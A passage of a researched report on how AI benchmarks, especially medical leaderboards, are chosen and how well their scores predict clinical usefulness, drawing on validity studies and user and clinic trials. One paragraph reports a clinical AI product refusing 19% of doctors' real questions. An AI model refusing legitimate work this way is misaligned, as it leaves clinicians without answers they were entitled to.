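| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 expert-level questions | LLM judge |

A rubric is a list of written grading criteria, and an LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. The two command-line tests and FrontierCode account for 40% of the index's weight, so a model that is good with software has a large advantage, including in half of the index's categories.

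Artificial Analysis's four published principles cover how to run tests, which should be standardised, unbiased, free of worked examples in the prompt, and transparent. The company explains why it includes particular tests mainly in its announcements. In September, it said that it wanted more complex and realistic tasks and more private test sets, to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It doubled the weight of private material to 40% and dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated.

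That change removed the last of the four benchmarks that builders had favoured most in 2025. The other three, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, were removed in January. Every evaluation in January's version has since been changed or dropped. The index may be better as a result, but scores from January and November measure different things.

The private test sets may also achieve less than the company hopes. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), which studies AI evaluation, examined 60 benchmarks from major developers' technical reports and found that public and private ones were similarly saturated. A developer who knows what kind of tasks a test contains can still train a model on similar ones, even if the answers are secret.

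Artificial Analysis has a more explicit rule for its single-field indexes. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. The Healthcare & Medical Index gives 25% each to medical knowledge and agentic knowledge work, 15% each to reasoning over long patient records and using software tools, and 10% each to reasoning and avoiding fabricated facts.

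This is a sensible way to set weights, but some of the tests behind the labels are not medical. The company describes the agentic component as "orchestrating EHR/pharmacy workflows" (an EHR is an electronic health record), but the scores come from AA-Briefcase, whose scenarios the company describes as business problems on its main methodology page. The tool-use scores come from AutomationBench-AA, which covers finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. Tests of general business work thus make up 40% of the healthcare index, which does not include HealthBench.

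### Researchers who reuse earlier choices

Researchers have a good reason to reuse their predecessors' tests, because a new model's score means little without older scores to compare it with. Sayed and Schuldt compared four medical leaderboards and found that all of them used PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Three also used MedQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, which consist of exam questions. The published evaluations of five systems, including GPT-4 and the open medical model Meditron, all used MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA.

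A leaderboard's choice of benchmarks can continue to influence research after the leaderboard stops being updated. The Open LLM Leaderboard is no longer updated, but it remains a large public store of comparable scores, and many academic studies draw on it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) included it in a survey of influential evaluations because it had been so widely cited. That is reasonable in a study of influence, but it is riskier to use the same scores to draw conclusions about what current models can do.

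### Practical pressures

AIME suits almost everyone who chooses benchmarks. The problems are public, each answer is a whole number that a short program can check, and the exam costs little to run. It is well known, and it was still hard in spring 2025, when the best models scored about 30% to 40%, according to the Hugging Face slides *Panorama of LM evaluations* (Fourrier, 2025). Even a builder not trying to support a particular claim about its model would have had good reasons to report it. But requiring any of these advantages in a benchmark excludes certain kinds of work.

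Hospitals cannot simply publish their patients' records, so requiring public data, as in the rule that kept MIMIC-based benchmarks out of Medmarks, excludes a lot of clinical work. MedHELM, a medical suite maintained at Stanford, has 35 benchmarks. Sayed and Schuldt count 14 as public, seven as available on approval and 14 as private, so an operator who insisted on public data would lose most of the suite. Tasks that begin with a real chart, such as summarising a patient's history before an appointment, are most at risk. Invented records can replace some of this material if someone who knows real records makes them realistic.

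Automatic grading works best when there is one right answer. All 23 tasks in BBH had to have multiple-choice or exact-match answers. IFEval checks whether a model followed an instruction about format, such as including a certain keyword, because a program can check that strictly. It ignores the quality of the content. Tests graded this way leave out tasks such as explaining a diagnosis to a worried patient, which a clinician can do well in many ways. They also penalise caution: *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that they generally give no credit for "I don't know", which is sometimes the right thing for a clinician to say.

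LLM judges make it possible to grade longer and more open-ended answers, and they now do at least part of the grading for 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. But Fourrier warns that they tend to favour their own output and longer answers, and that the judges themselves need to be evaluated.

Cost limits both the number of tasks and their length. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's computing cluster, and users voted on which models to test first. Agentic tasks are much more expensive than exam questions. AA-Briefcase allows a model up to 500 steps per task, and the company runs each of the 91 tasks only once. Even this test, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, includes no live interaction with colleagues, and the model starts each task without its own earlier work. Cheap tests thus tend to exclude work that depends on other people's replies or on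 following a case over time, such as a doctor adjusting a treatment after seeing how the patient responds.

Familiar benchmarks help readers interpret scores. They also save labour; the Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, could take its tasks from an existing software library. But favouring them puts tasks with no established test at a disadvantage, including new kinds of work and the routines of a small specialty. Builders seem to be under less pressure than researchers to use familiar benchmarks, since 71.9% of the benchmarks in the study by Baack and colleagues were no more than about three years old.

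Finally, a benchmark must be hard enough to separate the leading models. As Fourrier puts it, "Evals are only interesting if they are hard." That is true for someone who wants to know which model is ahead, but a hospital may care more about routine tasks that every leading model nearly always gets right. Suppose one model copies medication lists correctly 99% of the time and another 99.9%. The gap is less than one point on a leaderboard, and a test with 100 lists would probably not detect it, so an operator could fairly call the benchmark saturated and drop it. But over 10,000 patients, the first model would get about 100 lists wrong and the second about 10.

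## What do medical leaderboards test, and what do they leave out?

Medical leaderboards that use exam questions mainly test whether a model can pick the right answer to a short, self-contained question. They leave out most of the work that comes before and after that answer, such as finding the facts in a patient's record, writing to colleagues and checking weeks later whether a treatment worked. Newer benchmarks cover some of this work, but public collections of patients' questions still contain little about long-term illness, test results or old age.

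### Three leaderboards and four shared datasets

Hugging Face's *The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* (2024) introduced a public ranking of models by their accuracy on four sources of questions:

| Dataset | Origin of the questions | What the model does | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | Picks one of four or five answers, usually about a described patient | 1,273 |
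| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training | Picks one of four answers, in 21 subjects | 6,100 |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | Reads an abstract and answers yes, no or maybe | 500 |
| MMLU (six subsets) | Academic and professional exams | Picks one of four answers | 1,089 |

Some of this material is only distantly related to patient care. About a third of the MMLU questions are on anatomy, medical genetics or college biology. One PubMedQA question is about whether mitochondria help remodel the leaves of the lace plant.

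To show why medical models need testing, the launch post describes how GPT-3 recommended tetracycline for a pregnant patient despite correctly explaining why the drug could harm the fetus. None of the four datasets would reveal such a mistake, because the model only picks an answer and writes neither an explanation nor advice that could contradict it.

MIRAGE, another medical leaderboard, has 7,663 questions. According to Sayed and Schuldt, they come from the same four sources and from BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. If MIRAGE uses the usual test sets, including a common 4,183-question version of MedMCQA, the four shared sources supply about 92% of its questions. The main difference is that MIRAGE uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. Doctors look things up too, so this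 is closer to practice than a closed-book exam. But the store holds research abstracts, textbooks, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia, and a doctor also needs to search the patient's own record.

*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) assembles a broader benchmark, ClinicBench, from 17 datasets covering 11 tasks. The exam-style datasets supply about a quarter of its roughly 25,000 test items. Six new datasets supply 11% of the items and cover drug recommendations, summaries of hospital stays, instructions for patients, questions about referral letters, and two tasks about new drugs.

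The extra tasks changed some rankings. PMC-LLaMA-13B, a medical model, beat the general model LLaMA-2-13B on all four exam-style datasets. The general model won on all four datasets that required writing: two of radiology summaries, one of hospital summaries and one of patient instructions. Anyone who used exam scores to choose between the two for writing summaries would have picked the worse one. Both models are long out of date, though, and GPT-4 came first on all 17 datasets, so the extra tasks did not change the overall winner.

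A benchmark can include a task and still measure it poorly. ClinicBench scores summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score badly. For drug recommendations, the model must list every suitable drug, but the reference answer contains only what a physician recommended in a particular conversation, so a suitable alternative counts as an error. GPT-4's score of 18.6 out of 100 on this task is therefore hard to interpret.

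### What an exam question leaves out

Here is an invented question in the style of MedQA:

> A 67-year-old man has had a dry cough for six weeks. He has no fever, weight loss or shortness of breath. He has high blood pressure and began taking lisinopril eight weeks ago. His lungs sound clear and his chest X-ray is normal. What is the best next step?
>
> (A) Start amoxicillin. (B) Replace lisinopril with losartan. (C) Order a CT scan of the chest. (D) Start a cough suppressant.

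The answer is B. Lisinopril can cause a dry cough, and losartan, which lowers blood pressure in a related way, rarely does. The question tests real medical knowledge, since the model has to connect the drug with the symptom. In a clinic, a doctor would also have to:

- find out that the man takes lisinopril, although he may not know its name and the list in his record may be out of date
- ask about fever, weight loss and breathlessness, and work out which of his other complaints matter
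- think of possible causes and treatments without a list of four
- compare his kidney function and potassium, which both drugs can affect, with earlier results
- explain the change and make sure that he doesn't take both drugs
- write the prescription, and a note that other clinicians can use
- check some weeks later that the cough has gone and his blood pressure is under control, and think again if not

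The question writer has already done the first three of these jobs for the model, and the others don't affect its score.

Clinicians say that such jobs are often harder than they look. Hassaan and Kavanagh (2026), in *57 Healthcare Professionals Told Us What They Need From AI*, surveyed 29 physicians, 11 pharmacists, seven other clinical staff and 10 administrators for the AI company Scale. Among other things, they asked which tasks look simple from the outside but are complex. An emergency physician named reading lab results. For example, a creatinine level (a marker of kidney function) that counts as normal can be dangerous in a patient whose usual level is much lower. An oncology pharmacist described approving a chemotherapy prescription, which looks like one click but requires considering the patient's lab results, organ function, earlier treatment cycles, accumulated toxicity and other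 drugs.

In interviews, specialists raised two concerns that a single exam question rarely captures. A radiologist in Britain's National Health Service stressed the patient's history: "The most important scan in radiology is the previous scan." An emergency physician at a US veterans' hospital was concerned about rare but dangerous conditions. Chest pain may well come from a strained muscle, but the doctor still has to rule out a tear in the aorta. The physician thought that current models tend to favour the most probable diagnosis, and exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis reward this tendency.

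The 47 clinical respondents also wrote three prompts each for an AI assistant. About 58% of the 141 prompts were requests to both gather data from several sources and produce a structured document. This is weak evidence about how clinicians spend their time, because respondents were told to imagine an assistant with full access to their systems, which invites requests to gather data. They were also a convenience sample, and Scale sells evaluation services, so it benefits if existing benchmarks look inadequate. The descriptions of particular tasks are more useful, because benchmark designers can check them against real cases.

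### Which tasks researchers have tested

Tests for routine work were already scarce before ChatGPT. Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2020 and catalogued 450 datasets for processing medical and biomedical language (*Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals*, 2022). They counted 205 as benchmarks, meaning that other researchers could obtain the data and there was a clear way to score results. Only 18 directly tested a clinical task, such as answering a doctor's question from a medical record. Another 117 tested technical components of such tasks, such as classifying clinical text.

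Blagec and colleagues then compared the benchmarks with a list of work activities that healthcare workers in an earlier study had rated by how much they wanted to automate them. Eleven of the 15 activities the workers most wanted to automate had no directly relevant benchmark. These included entering patient data, developing treatment plans, scheduling appointments and checking that patient information is accurate. Writing reports, which ranked first, had three benchmarks. Processing X-rays and other medical images had nine, more than any other activity, although it ranked last of the 15.

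This finding describes the field before LLMs became widely used. It also leaves out datasets that hospitals kept private, so it shows what a public leaderboard could have used rather than everything researchers had tested.

Early research on LLMs had a similar imbalance. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a review by Bedi, Liu and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, sorted 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. The table combines its figures with some from the preprint, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* (2024). One study could count towards several tasks.

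| Task | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, such as exam questions | 44.5% |
| Making diagnoses | 19.5% |
| Educating patients | 17.7% |
| Recommending treatments | 9.2% |
| Taking clinical notes | 0.8% |
| Writing referrals | 0.6% |
| Assigning billing codes | 0.2% |
| Writing prescriptions | 0.2% |

A share of 0.2% is a single study. The 5% figure for real patient data in Science News also comes from this review. The other studies used material such as exam questions and invented cases. Of all the studies reviewed, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% examined fairness, bias or toxicity, and 1.2% examined calibration and uncertainty, which includes whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

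The 5% is a share of studies, not of benchmarks or test questions, so a small trial of ChatGPT on one specialty's exam counts as much as a large benchmark suite. The reviewers worked mainly from titles and abstracts, with GPT-4 as a second reader. They read the methods sections only to settle disagreements, so they may have missed some uses of real data.

Later reviews of narrower fields found somewhat more variety. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) covers 187 studies, of which 24.1% used real patient data and another 25.7% did not give enough detail to tell. This doesn't show that the whole field has improved, because the review covers only one specialty and may have defined real data differently from the earlier review. Question answering still dominates research on models that can look things up. It appears in 56.7% of the 157 studies in *Evaluation Methods for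 Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), compared with 15.3% for writing summaries or reports.

Public leaderboards now include real clinical text. *BRIDGE* (2025) ranks 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. Sixty-eight tasks use notes from electronic health records or published case reports, and the other 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. MedHELM, which sorts medical work into 121 tasks, also departs from the exam-based pattern. But not every task based on real text is realistic. Many BRIDGE tasks involve classifying text or extracting terms from it, which Blagec and colleagues would probably have counted as components of clinical work.

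### Which patients and problems appear

A benchmark with realistic questions can still have few from the patients who need the most care. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) studied six public benchmarks of the kinds of questions the public asks. Two contain search queries, one contains posts to medical forums, one is HealthBench, and two contain invented cases with data from wearable devices. The researchers removed questions from health professionals, which left 18,707, and used GPT-5.2 to label most of these by the patient's age, the topic, the purpose and the kind of data included. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 questions and judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

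| Content of the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Patient is a child | 6.4% |
| Patient is over 65 | 4.6% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% |
| Lab results | 5.2% |
| Imaging reports | 3.8% |
| Text copied from a health record | 0.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% |

Small groups of questions have little effect on an overall score. If every question counted equally, a model that failed all 110 questions that contain text copied from a health record would lose only 0.6 percentage points. Reporting a separate score for each group would help with the larger ones, such as the 1,037 questions about managing chronic disease. It would not help much with tuberculosis, which has only 25 questions, because a score of 80% on those would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

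Most questions about suicide are also in the wrong kind of benchmark for testing chatbots. Of the 73 questions that mention suicidal thoughts, 62 are forum posts, and only nine are in the group that contains HealthBench and the wearable data. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the scores about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal person over several messages.

Rajkomar and colleagues compare the shares with visits to doctors' offices in the United States, where chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits and preventive care for 23%. The comparison probably overstates the mismatch, because people may not ask a chatbot about the same things they see a doctor for. A sample of real health questions to chatbots would be a better standard. The share of older patients is probably an underestimate, since the labels depend on what a question mentions. A 70-year-old who asks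 about knee pain without giving an age would count as a standard adult.

The wearable data lower the other shares. Their 3,271 prompts come from just 857 invented cases, and every prompt was automatically labeled "general health advice". Without them, the share for chronic disease rises from 5.5% to 6.7%, and the share for lab results from 5.2% to 6.4%. Both are still small, so the main finding holds for these six benchmarks. It doesn't apply directly to MedQA or other exam datasets, which the study did not cover. The researchers, all Apple employees, also did not test whether models do worse on the rarer kinds of question, and they argue that current scores can't show whether they do.

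### Is there a gap between knowledge and practice?

Benchmarks that imitate clinical work have become more common. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, found 39 medical benchmarks in a search that ended in August 2025. They report that 21 test knowledge, 15 test practice and three test both, but their table labels 19 as knowledge, 17 as practice and three as both. Two benchmarks labeled as practice might explain the difference, since one consists of questions from the Swedish licensing exam and the other includes questions in the style of the US exam. Counting both as knowledge would give the published totals. Of the 17 benchmarks labeled as practice in the table, 14 date from 2024 or 2025.

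The review's main claim is that leading models score 84–90% on knowledge benchmarks but only 45–69% on practice benchmarks. Gong and colleagues call this a "knowledge-practice gap" and conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. But the two ranges come from different benchmarks, models and measures, as these results from the review show:

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Result | Measure |
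|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Exam questions | GPT-4 | 78.6% | Correct answers |
| DiagnosisArena | Difficult cases from medical journals | o3-mini | 45.8% | Correct first diagnoses |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | o3 | 60% | Points under a rubric |
| MedAgentBench | Tasks in a simulated health record system | Claude 3.5 | 69.7% | Completed tasks |

A model that earns 60% of the points on HealthBench has not necessarily handled 60% of the conversations well. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Practising physicians averaged 20% on DiagnosisArena, less than half of o3-mini's score. The more likely explanation for these low scores is that the cases are very hard. The review's reasoning would instead imply that physicians have an even wider gap between knowledge and practice than the models do.

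The size of the gap also depends on which results one picks. In the review's detailed table, no knowledge benchmark reaches the 84–90% range, and the best result on Spain's licensing exams, 69.2%, is slightly below the MedAgentBench result. Elsewhere, the review cites a MedQA score of 96% for o1-preview. Gong and colleagues write that the measures "are not directly comparable" and express low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks. All the scores are from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

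A fair test would give the same models the same cases and change only the format. Gong and colleagues cite research closer to this, in which diagnostic accuracy was 82% on written case descriptions but 62.7% in conversations with several turns. This is better evidence that written cases can make models look more capable than they would be with a patient, at least at diagnosis. A leaderboard of written cases could still rank the models correctly, though, if every model lost about 19 points in conversation.

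## Do medical benchmark scores predict usefulness in the clinic?

Medical benchmark scores are a fair guide to which models write better answers to medical questions, including real questions from doctors. They seem to be a worse guide to how well models handle hospital notes. High scores also have not meant that people make better decisions when they use the model.

Benchmark scores could predict either how models rank in the clinic or how well they perform there. A hospital that has decided to buy a model mainly needs the ranking, while one still deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know how often the model will be right on the hospital's own work. Most of the research shows that models perform worse outside the exam than on it, which is a finding about level of performance. Fewer studies test whether the ranking stays the same, even though leaderboards are used to rank models.

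### Exam questions and hospital notes

Researchers have validated licensing exams for people, for instance by studying how doctors' scores on the US exam relate to their later professional success. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see no good reason to assume that the exams work the same way for LLMs. To test this, they compared MedQA with patient records from a large academic medical centre.

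They began with criterion validity, the degree to which a test score correlates with an outside measure of the same ability. Predictive validity is one form of it. The correct answer to each MedQA question was a drug or a diagnosis. The researchers looked up its standard code and found 10 progress notes in which a physician had named the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. For example, they would match a question whose answer was "losartan" with notes on 10 real patients whose doctors had written losartan into the plan. The models then worked on these cases without a list of options.

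| Model | MedQA questions | Hospital notes | Notes whose matching question the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam questions and first on the real notes. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but the rank correlation calculated from their table is −0.04, which is close to zero. With only seven models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, so its low rank there may reflect non-response more than medical knowledge, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to 0.12.

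Alaa and colleagues conclude that getting an exam question right barely predicts success with similar patients, because the figures in the last column are not much higher than the overall figures in the column before it. That comparison hides much of the link, since the overall figures already include the cases in the last column. A better comparison is with the cases whose question the model got wrong. Assuming every question had the same number of notes, JSL MedLlama was right on 49% of the notes when it had answered the matching question correctly, and on about 18% when it hadn't. The gap is at least 27 points for four of the seven models, and about three points for GPT-4.

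Most of these models handled patients better when they had correctly answered similar exam questions, although some topics may be easier in both formats. But exam scores did not correctly rank the models by how well they handled patients. This can happen if models also differ in abilities the exam doesn't test, such as finding the relevant facts in a long note.

The second test, of content validity (whether the items represent the field), supports this explanation. The researchers used software to pick out the medical concepts in both kinds of text and found far more in the hospital notes. Compared with the notes, MedQA also had too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment. The third test, of construct validity, was the change in ranking.

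The matching was crude, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. Two patients who take the same drug may have little else in common. The answer key also relied on one doctor's decision, so a reasonable alternative could count as an error. The result is a reason to repeat the exercise with current models, but it doesn't settle whether MedQA is a good benchmark. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals repeat it on their own computers and publish only the validation scores, so that patient data would stay in the hospital.

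### What a correlation of 0.59 permits

Kim and Yoon (2025) compared many more models in *Questioning Our Questions*. They gathered 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies published between January 2023 and January 2025, then compared the models' rankings on each clinical task with their rankings on 15 benchmarks. MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.39 for PubMedQA and 0.30 for the anatomy questions from MMLU.

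Kendall's tau between MedQA and the clinical task was 0.52, which means that both put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. As with agreement between benchmarks, that is enough to rule out models that are far behind but not to choose between closely ranked ones. The correlation also doesn't measure how well the models perform.

The average also conceals large differences between kinds of work:

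| Kind of clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from texts | 0.28 | 13 |

For extracting information, Kendall's tau was 0.20, which means that MedQA scores put about 60% of model pairs in the right order. A hospital that wants a model to extract facts from its records would learn very little from a MedQA ranking.

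Even these figures probably overstate how well MedQA predicts clinical performance, because the study partly measured how well one exam predicts another. Kim and Yoon describe the results they collected as real-world clinical performance, but 39% came from written case descriptions, 23% from quizzes and 16% from board examinations, and two-thirds used multiple-choice questions. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 for tasks taken from board examinations and 0.54 for those based on case descriptions.

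The data are also sparse. The average task had results for only 3.6 models, and with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. More than 40% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the available scores.

The study's results for non-medical benchmarks deserve more attention than Kim and Yoon give them. GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, and HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52, both close to MedQA's 0.59. MedQA therefore seems to predict clinical performance mostly because it measures general ability, as almost any good benchmark would, and only a little because of its medical content. In line with this, open models with extra medical training did not do substantially better on clinical tasks than general models of similar size.

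### When the wording changes

A benchmark usually presents each question once, in calm and consistent language, but patients may be frightened, ramble or contradict themselves. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested how GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max responded when the story around a medical problem changed in these ways.

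Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score from 6.53 to 3.98, a 39% drop and the largest among the four models. Other models did better under stress than without it. When the researchers introduced contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five of the 40 cases, and the other three models never did. But all four were equally consistent in recognising which problem was more urgent.

Changes in wording lower some models' scores more than others', so a ranking based on neutrally worded questions may not hold for an anxious patient's messages.

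Newer models may do better than these, since developers have had time to work on such failures. But a higher score on neutrally worded questions wouldn't show that, so the newer models need the stress test too. Benchmark operators could fix this weakness without running a trial, by adding several versions of each case and reporting the worst result next to the average.

### Real questions from doctors

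Exam scores were a much better predictor in a study that Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Dennstädt describes the design in *Medicine: Leading LLMs clearly outperform specialized small language models*. The researchers compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer clinicians' questions. All five were tested on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench tasks. They also answered 100 anonymised questions that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own GPT system during their work. Twelve US physicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had written each one.

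| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' real questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models beat the clinical products on all three tests. The five systems ranked in the same order on MedQA as in the physicians' evaluation, but not on HealthBench. The MedQA result is evidence that exam scores have some value.

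MedQA was less good at predicting the size of the gaps. On MedQA, Claude led OpenEvidence by 0.6 percentage points, or three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. On the doctors' questions, they were 0.28 points apart, the largest gap between neighbours in the table. Gemini beat Claude by seven percentage points on MedQA but by only 0.10 points on the doctors' questions. A buyer who looked only at MedQA would have seen a big difference between these two general models and almost none between Claude and OpenEvidence, a clinical product. HealthBench showed the divide between general models and clinical products much more clearly, with 14 points between Claude and OpenEvidence.

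The results on the real questions also call for caution. Doctors had typed these questions into a general chatbot, so they may suit general chatbots. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of them, compared with 1–3% for the general models. A company might choose to have its product refuse when it lacks a good source, and some hospitals might prefer that. The physicians' safety ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the systems. *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation* reports that Natalie Khalil, a biomedical engineer who develops a tool for peer review, found 12 methodological problems in the study and concluded that its design could not support its central claims.

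A hundred questions from one hospital are too few to rank the three general models, whose averages are within 0.10 of each other. They are better evidence of the gap between the two groups, which is nearly three times as large and appeared on every test. But the evaluation covered only the written answers. Also, a doctor who asks a precise question and can judge the reply is about the best user a model could have.

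### Members of the public with a chatbot

Most people do not use chatbots this well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted. The data date from August to October 2024.

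Each participant read up to two of 10 invented scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They had to choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

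| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

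Conversations broke down at two points. First, participants often didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, well below their results when given the whole scenario. Second, participants often failed to pick out the right suggestion. A model named 2.21 conditions on average, only 34% of them correct, and the participant had to decide which to believe.

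The models caused some of the failures. For example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

The results also bear on rankings. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8%, a lead of about 16 points. With real users, the lead almost disappeared. The reported test statistics imply that users of either model scored within about two points of the control group. A leaderboard based on the models' own answers would correctly have ranked GPT-4o well ahead, but the difference would have mattered very little to these users.

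Bean and colleagues also tried two substitutes for human participants. One was a set of 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models typically reached the 60% pass mark, and in several cases scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Across scenarios, the models' scores on the questions were largely unrelated to users' results. Some of this may be noise, since only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain.

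The other substitute was a patient simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients did better than real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all 10 simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results were only weakly related to those of real participants for the course of action, and not at all for the conditions. Adding a simulated conversation may therefore not make a benchmark realistic, although a better simulation might.

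The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might try harder. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search works well. Newer models might also ask more questions before they answer. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

### Trials in clinics

Two later studies used LLMs to assist health workers, rather than patients, in real care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, to work with or without AI Consult, a tool in the electronic record that checks their decisions. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

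The tool improved notes and clinical decisions and appeared safe, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The tool did not measurably improve patients' health. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, the medical news site ReachMD reports.

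The result is compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm to patients. With two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 points either way, and it is wider after accounting for each clinician treating many patients. Detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same tool, covered only 39,849 visits even with OpenAI's help.

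*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Nigeria, needed fewer patients because it checked decisions directly. Health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. Physicians on site saw the same patients and assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests showed who had certain common conditions. The workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Reviewers who read the notes afterwards also preferred the assisted versions. But the tool did not make the workers better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them.

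The Nigerian result raises doubts about expert ratings as well as exam scores. HealthBench and the NYU study both use physicians' criteria or ratings to assess written answers. In Nigeria, favourable opinions of the written notes did not come with better testing decisions. Experts' ratings of text are probably closer to practice than multiple-choice scores, but neither directly measures what happens to the patient.

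Neither trial can settle whether leaderboards predict usefulness, because each compared using a tool with using none. To test a ranking, researchers would have to give clinicians several models with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones helped more. Bean and colleagues came closest, testing three models.

### Can a score ever justify deployment?

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, argue that hospitals should use benchmarks to find candidate models, but never to justify deploying one. They point out that some models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, which follow what happens after a model goes into use, and policies that reward developers for producing such evidence.

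The abstract of *Position* exists in two versions. According to one, benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness". According to the version on the conference's site, they "often tell us very little" about it. The first claim sounds stronger but is easier to defend, because a few models with good scores and bad results are enough to show that a good score is not sufficient. The second depends on how much information scores provide, and the evidence on that is mixed. MedQA scores gave a good deal of information about how well five systems would answer doctors' questions, but very little about how much a chatbot would help the public.

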